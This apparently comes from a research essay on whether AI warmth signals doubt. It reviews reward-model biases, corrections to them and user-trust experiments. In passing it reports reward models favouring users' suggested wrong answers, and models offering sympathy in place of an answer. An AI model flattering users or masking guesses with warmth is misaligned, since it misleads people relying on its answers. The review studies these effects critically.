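In Ghate and colleagues' style comparisons, reward models tended to prefer the colder of two replies that took the same position. This is consistent with the negative value for warmth when a reply gives a verdict. The study did not compare warm and cold replies that failed to answer.

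The closest such comparison comes from greetings. Cheng and colleagues found that people generally preferred less human-like replies, but when the user had only said hello, the preferred replies were 3% more human-like than the rejected ones. "Hi! How can I help you?" and "State your query" contain the same information, so people have little to judge except tone.

Someone who says hello hasn't asked a question, though, while the woman with the tingling hand has, and she may find sympathy without an answer more irritating than a curt reply. The difference is also small, and it concerns human-like tone, which is related to warmth but not the same thing.

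Li and colleagues found that replies without a stance were the warmest, although their labelling produced part of that pattern. One would also expect this pattern if training had rewarded warmth more when a reply gave no judgement.

Researchers could test the idea with existing data. The regression that Sharma and colleagues used adds up a separate effect for each feature, so it can't detect that one feature matters more in the presence of another. A small extension would allow for this:

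r = a × warmth + b × no verdict + c × (warmth × no verdict) + d × admission

The effect of warmth is then a when a reply gives a verdict and a + c when it doesn't. In the worked example, a is −0.2, b is 0, c is 0.6 and d is −0.5. If c were near zero in real choices, preference training would be an unlikely source of the link between uncertainty and warmth, however much raters liked warmth overall. The regression should also include the user's mood.

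An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could take one reply that gives a verdict and one that doesn't, add the same sympathetic sentence to both, and ask people to choose between the versions of each reply with and without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues' method of rewriting replies would suit this well.

### Correcting the rewards

Developers can reduce the penalty for doubt without collecting new ratings. Fein and colleagues do it inside the reward model:

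1. They give the reward model the same answers in hedged and direct form, and record its activations, h, just before it computes the score.
2. They subtract the average activations for direct answers from the average for hedged ones, and scale the result to a length of one. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging.
3. For each new reply, they remove the part of the activations that lies along this direction: new h = h − α(p · h)p. With α = 1 they remove all of it. If h were (3, 4) and p were (0, 1), for instance, the new h would be (3, 0).
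4. The reward model computes its score from the new activations.

The correction made all five reward models score hedged answers more favourably. They now scored hedged answers above direct ones on questions where they had picked a wrong answer when no hedges were present, but still scored direct answers higher where they had picked the right one. Their average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

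This is close to what the worked example calls for, because doubt is rewarded when it is appropriate. However, the score is based on the reward model's uncertainty, not the chat model's. A large chat model may correctly answer a question that a small reward model gets wrong, and the corrected score could then train the chat model to hedge when its confidence is high.

Correcting a reward model too strongly for confidence labels can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the highest-scoring label matched the answer's correctness. A full-strength correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

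The reward models' bias towards agreeing with the user was harder to remove. Even on questions they could answer correctly by themselves, they favoured a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time if the user had suggested it. Removing a single direction couldn't reduce this bias without side effects, such as less agreement when the user was right.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward model with added pairs in which the vague, flattering or padded version was marked as worse. Across five such biases, its disagreement with human majorities fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

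In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with a list of explicit criteria. They used a language model to turn Claude's constitution into 329 criteria, including one for overstating certainty, and used 89 in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores on these criteria. The initial weights, estimated from a model's rankings of replies, encouraged sycophancy. When the researchers penalised sycophancy, the models they trained became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of training.

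To score sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues compare each reply with new replies to the same message with the user's opinion removed. A similar comparison, between replies to a clear and a vague version of the same question, could detect comfort that depends on the model's uncertainty. This would need its own criterion, because a weighted sum that scores warmth and missing answers separately can penalise either one wherever it occurs, but can't single out warmth offered in place of an answer.

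## Could warmth be an honest sign of doubt?

If training makes models warmer when they have no good answer, an attentive user could treat an unusually warm reply as a hint that the model is guessing. The signal account requires both that warmth is more common when the model is likely to be wrong and that readers take it as a sign of doubt. If only one condition holds, readers either miss the hint or distrust kind replies for no reason.

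### When a doctor says "possibly"

People have similar trouble interpreting each other. Much of the research on this is based on politeness theory, which Sirota and Juanchich (2015) describe in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*. According to the theory, everyone has a "face", a public self-image that they try to protect. It includes the wish to be liked and approved of, and the wish to be free and independent. Bad news and criticism threaten a listener's face, so speakers soften them, often with the same words they use to express doubt.

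Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same statement about deafness. The two conditions are about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then chose between two explanations for the word "possibly": the doctor wasn't sure, or the doctor wanted to break the news tactfully.

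| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who heard tact | 17% | 60% |
| Best-fitting probability, among those who heard doubt | 57% | 55% |
| Best-fitting probability, among those who heard tact | 71% | 74% |
| Best-fitting probability, all participants | 59% | 67% |

People took "possibly" to mean a higher probability when the news was worse. Whether they thought the doctor was being tactful or was unsure accounts for most of the difference. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both statements gave almost the same probability for each condition. However, all the participants answered the question about tact last, so someone who had already given a high probability for deafness might have called the doctor tactful to justify it.

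This is a problem for the signal account. A patient who hears tact concludes that the doctor is fairly sure and the news is bad, not that the doctor is unsure. If a model very gently tells the woman with the tingling hand that she possibly has a serious condition, she may take this as a diagnosis.

Listeners who suspect a speaker of tact are often right about the motive. Sirota and Juanchich asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance of something bad, either a second-hand car breaking down or shares losing value. Participants picked one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and gave their reason. About 42% of the reasons concerned saving face, either the friend's (being tactful) or their own (avoiding blame if they were wrong).

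Across the two stories, speakers who said they were being tactful understated the risk 39% of the time, compared with 10% for those who said they just wanted to inform. But the tactful speakers also overstated it 32% of the time, about as often as the informative ones. Tact therefore mostly makes the phrase less informative, and a listener can't recover the truth by assuming that a tactful speaker always means something worse.

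These speakers gave their reasons afterwards, so they may have been rationalising. In an earlier study, *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, Juanchich and Sirota (2013) told participants which goal to pursue. Those told to be tactful conveyed a lower risk than those told to be informative.

### Softness without any doubt

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned the conflict between honesty and kindness into a formula. Someone has recited a poem and asks a friend how good it was. The friend privately rates it from zero to three hearts, and each possible wording has a value to her of

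U = a × ln P(s | w) + b × E(hearts | w) + c × ln P(φ | w) − cost

Here w is the wording and s is the speaker's true rating. The first term is highest when the listener guesses the true rating. The second is the number of hearts the listener expects after hearing the wording, so good news raises it. The third is highest when the listener believes the speaker has a particular mixture of honesty and kindness, φ. Longer wordings lower the total slightly. The weights a, b and c show how much the speaker cares about each goal, and she tends to choose the wording with the highest total.

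The first two terms are enough to show how the model works. Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts and the listener would react as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Wording | Chance the listener gives to zero hearts | Chance the listener gives to one heart | Hearts expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 80% | 20% | 0.2 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 20% | 40% | 1.3 |
| "It was amazing" | 1% | 5% | 2.7 |

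The best wording then depends on the weights.

| Weight on information and on kindness | "Terrible" | "Wasn't terrible" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | **−0.10** | −0.74 | −2.41 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.03 | **0.14** | −0.22 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.01 | **1.97** |

A mostly honest speaker is blunt, a mostly kind one lies, and one who cares about both says "It wasn't terrible".

Yoon and colleagues tested the full formula on 202 people, who chose among eight wordings after learning the speaker's rating and goal. When the performance was bad and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, participants more often chose phrases such as "It wasn't terrible". The data were at least 50,000 times as probable under the full formula as under any version without one of the terms, including the third. For speakers with both goals, the estimated weights were 0.54 for appearing honest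 and kind, 0.36 for information and 0.11 for kindness itself.

The speakers in this experiment always knew what they thought of the poem and still softened their words, so soft wording alone isn't evidence of doubt.

The same formula, however, gives some support to the signal account. Suppose the mostly honest speaker in the first row can't decide between zero hearts and one. Averaging the information term over the two ratings gives a total of −0.58 for "It was terrible" and −0.49 for "It wasn't terrible", so she now prefers the softer wording even though her weights haven't changed. A blunt statement is less informative when she may be wrong, so she gives up less information by being kind. A language model with similar goals could become gentler as its confidence falls, without any intention to mislead. The signal is ambiguous, though, because an unsure speaker with the first set of weights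 says exactly the same thing as a certain speaker with the second.

### Models soften their words too

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, gave the poem task to language models. GPT-4o's choices correlated at 0.75 with those of Yoon and colleagues' participants, and Llama 3.3 70B's at 0.67, while the smallest models' choices barely resembled people's. When a performance was bad and the speaker had both goals, the best open model also preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". Models matched people less well when the only goal was to inform, and sometimes still softened their words where people would be blunt.

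In a second experiment, people and three models wrote their own feedback, and new participants preferred the models' version in 66% of comparisons. The preference was strongest, at 72%, when the goal was to be informative. Participants may have preferred the models' feedback partly because it was more formal or longer. When a performance was bad, the models often gave a compliment followed by "but" and a suggestion.

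*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), a longer version of the study, analyzes the kinds of politeness used. Positive politeness builds rapport through compliments and interest in the other person, and negative politeness avoids imposing on them through hedges and indirect wording. Warmth as defined here is mostly positive politeness. The models relied too heavily on negative politeness, even in situations where people would build rapport. A user might find such replies cold or insincere.

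The models were given the speaker's exact rating of the performance, so their hedges couldn't reflect doubt about that rating. The results also show that a model can hedge heavily without being warm.

### How much could a reader learn from warmth?

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right. It is warm in 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so the first condition holds by a wide margin. It also says "I'm not sure" in 5% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones.

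| Type of answer | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 240 | 120 | 67% |
| Not warm | 560 | 80 | 88% |
| Says "I'm not sure" | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Doesn't say so | 760 | 100 | 88% |

In this example, warmth is a real but weak sign that an answer may be wrong. It should lower a reader's estimate that the answer is right from 80% to 67%, so the answer is still probably right, whereas "I'm not sure" should lead her to expect a wrong answer.

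The difference comes from a simple rule:

odds of being wrong, given the sign = overall odds of being wrong × (share of wrong answers with the sign ÷ share of right answers with the sign)

The overall odds that an answer is wrong are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Warmth is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, so the odds for a warm answer are 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. "I'm not sure" is ten times as common in wrong answers, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.5. A warm answer would be more likely wrong than right only if warmth were more than four times as common in wrong answers.

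If a model is nearly always warm, like those that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested, its warmth can't be much of a sign of doubt. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time and warm in 90% of its right answers. Even if all its wrong answers were warm too, 78% of its warm answers would be right, which is barely below the 80% for all answers.

The user's mood is a more serious problem, because it can make warmth look like a signal even when it is useless to every individual reader. In the next example, the model's warmth depends only on mood. It is warm in all replies to distressed users and in 20% of replies to calm ones, whether or not it is right.

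| Users | Answers | Share right | Warm answers | Share right among warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 800 | 87.5% | 160 | 87.5% |
| Distressed | 200 | 50% | 200 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 360 | 67% |

The bottom row still shows warmth in 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. But a calm user should trust a warm answer exactly as much as a plain one. A distressed user always gets a warm answer, so the warmth can't help her decide whether to believe it. An outside observer who saw only the model's answers could use warmth to predict errors, but the user already knows her own mood, so she would learn nothing from the warmth. The first condition therefore has to hold among users in the same mood.

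No known study provides real values for these tables. The tables also leave out replies with no verdict, such as "Be gentle with yourself tonight", which are neither right nor wrong. A reader who notices that such a reply doesn't answer her question doesn't need its warmth as a sign of doubt.

### Friendliness makes readers more trusting

There is more evidence on the second condition, and most of it is unfavourable. In *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents. For each question, such as the capital of Estonia, players saw only the start of the agent's reply, for instance "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later for no points. Both agents used the same expressions of confidence, but one began half its replies with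 a greeting.

| Greeting | Change in perceived warmth | Change in perceived competence | Change in reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49% | +7% | +2.9% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +45% | +15% | +2.5% |
| "I'm here to help." | +26% | +3% | +0.1% |
| Average of all five greetings | +33% | +8% | +1.7% |

Players judged the friendlier agent more competent and relied on it slightly more, the opposite of what we would expect if they took warmth as a sign of doubt. Players who thought the greetings made the agent more competent also relied on it more, and perceived competence predicted reliance better than perceived warmth did. However, a cheerful greeting is very different from sympathy for a frightened person, so the size of the effect may differ when a model offers sympathy.

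A second experiment in the same paper gives more support to the idea that warmth could signal doubt. Players relied less on moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's...", when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. They judged each phrase against how the agent usually spoke. In principle, users could learn a model's usual tone in the same way and notice when it becomes warmer. But they would also need to know how often the warmer answers were wrong, and people who ask about relationships or vague symptoms may never find out.

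*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on health advice. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and got a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Participants found the answer more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

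Some participants also saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong, and others had a button to check it. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Only people who clicked the button became more sceptical, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. If an explicit warning icon has no effect, a warm tone seems unlikely to put people on their guard. The study doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, though, because a conversational answer can also seem more tailored to the question. Every answer was also false, so the results don't show whether people would have trusted true ones as much.

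Users may rarely think about warmth. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), only seven participants mentioned it in their answers. Three saw it as good, including one who trusted the chatbot partly because of its enthusiasm. Four saw it as bad, including one who noted that the chatbot was often wrong despite being cheerful. That participant had noticed that tone and accuracy were unrelated, but didn't describe warmth as a sign of doubt.

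*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier research in which warmth subtly led people to accept AI answers when uncertainty was high. If that result holds generally, warmth would have the wrong effect for a sign of doubt, because it would lead people to accept answers they ought to check.

### Even open doubt has modest effects

Tone is a much less explicit cue than a label stating the model's confidence, so experiments with labels suggest the most we could expect from tone. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed, indicating high or low confidence.

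Participants rated accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, giving answers marked as low confidence an average of 3.62 and those marked as high confidence 3.77. Even the wrong answers averaged 3.62, above the midpoint of 3. Each person saw only one screenshot, so a side-by-side comparison might have produced a larger effect. Still, if an open statement of low confidence lowers the rating by only 0.15 points, a reader is unlikely to infer much doubt from a sympathetic phrase like "That sounds really frightening".

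Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Their trust fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. This gives developers a reason to make models admit doubt, but only if users discover the errors.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, found that doubt had a more useful effect when the reply expressed it. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw AI answers, half of which were wrong. In one version, half the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" instead of "Yes" or "No". Another version used an impersonal opening, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

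| Version | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person version differed significantly from the AI that expressed no doubt. People without AI did at least as well as any group that had it, because they saw no wrong AI answers that could mislead them.

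Kim and colleagues added doubt to answers at random, so it did not indicate which were wrong. It still helped overall because the AI was wrong half the time. In the first-person version, doubt lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If the AI were right 80% of the time, adding doubt to every answer would lose about 2.4 correct decisions per hundred and gain only 1.7. If doubt instead appeared in 5% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, as in the invented example, it would lose about 0.1 and gain 0.8. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and people might respond more strongly to doubt they had learned to trust. But they show why the first condition matters even when readers understand the signal.

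Other findings are less favourable. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which people accepted fewer AI answers when the AI hedged, but were no more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking a model's uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. A show of doubt can evidently increase trust in whatever comes with it, perhaps because people take such detailed marks as evidence of care.

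Tone can also affect how closely people read without changing how much they say they trust the model. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 participants each read a model's reasoning about a moral situation, and the reasoning often contained a planted error. Compared with neutral wording, confident words such as "definitely" cut the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39%, but made no significant difference to trust or to agreement with the model's judgement. A study of warmth that only asked people whether they trusted a reply could therefore miss an important effect on how closely they read it.

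### The case for a gentle admission

In the most defensible version of the signal account, warmth has a smaller role. The model states its doubt openly, and the warmth helps the user to hear it. In the kind admission to the woman with the tingling hand, "I don't know what is causing it" states the doubt, and "a week of this must be wearing you down" makes it easier to accept.

This avoids the conflict in Yoon and colleagues' formula, which counts only good news as kindness. On that definition, a speaker can be kinder only by making the listener believe that things are better than they are. But sympathy for a frightened person needn't change what she believes about her hand, whereas reassurance does, so only reassurance brings honesty and kindness into conflict.

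Kim and colleagues' results give this version some indirect support. First-person doubt worked at least as well as impersonal doubt, so a personal voice doesn't seem to obscure the message. A personal voice isn't the same as warmth, however, and participants didn't find the first-person version any more human-like. Most of those who saw some form of doubt also interpreted it usefully, with 102 of 186 saying that the system had been unable to answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought the doubt was a pose, such as an attempt to "appear more human", or a way to avoid liability.

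But participants were less willing to use the system when it expressed doubt in the first person, rating their willingness 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 when it expressed no doubt. One participant called the system "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it. Developers who watch such ratings have an incentive to remove admissions of doubt, similar to the incentive raters create when they mark down hedged answers. If warmth made up for some of the lost goodwill, it could help keep honest replies from being removed during training and product testing. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed already saw a low-confidence label as a friendly gesture, a way for the chatbot to "let you at least know we're trying".

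The research on how patients react to doctors' reassurance and candour suggests the same thing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of saying "I don't know" kindly rather than flatly.

An experiment could compare four replies to the woman's message. All would recommend the same test, differing only in whether they expressed sympathy and whether they admitted ignorance. Participants would estimate how sure the model was and how likely the hand was to be harmless, and say whether they would book an appointment. If the strict signal account is right, sympathy alone should make the model seem less sure. On the more modest version, it needn't, but people who read the admission with sympathy should remember the doubt and act on it at least as often as people who read the admission without it. If the sympathetic reply left them thinking the hand was probably fine, the sympathy would have cancelled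 the effect of the admission, even though every sentence in the reply was true.
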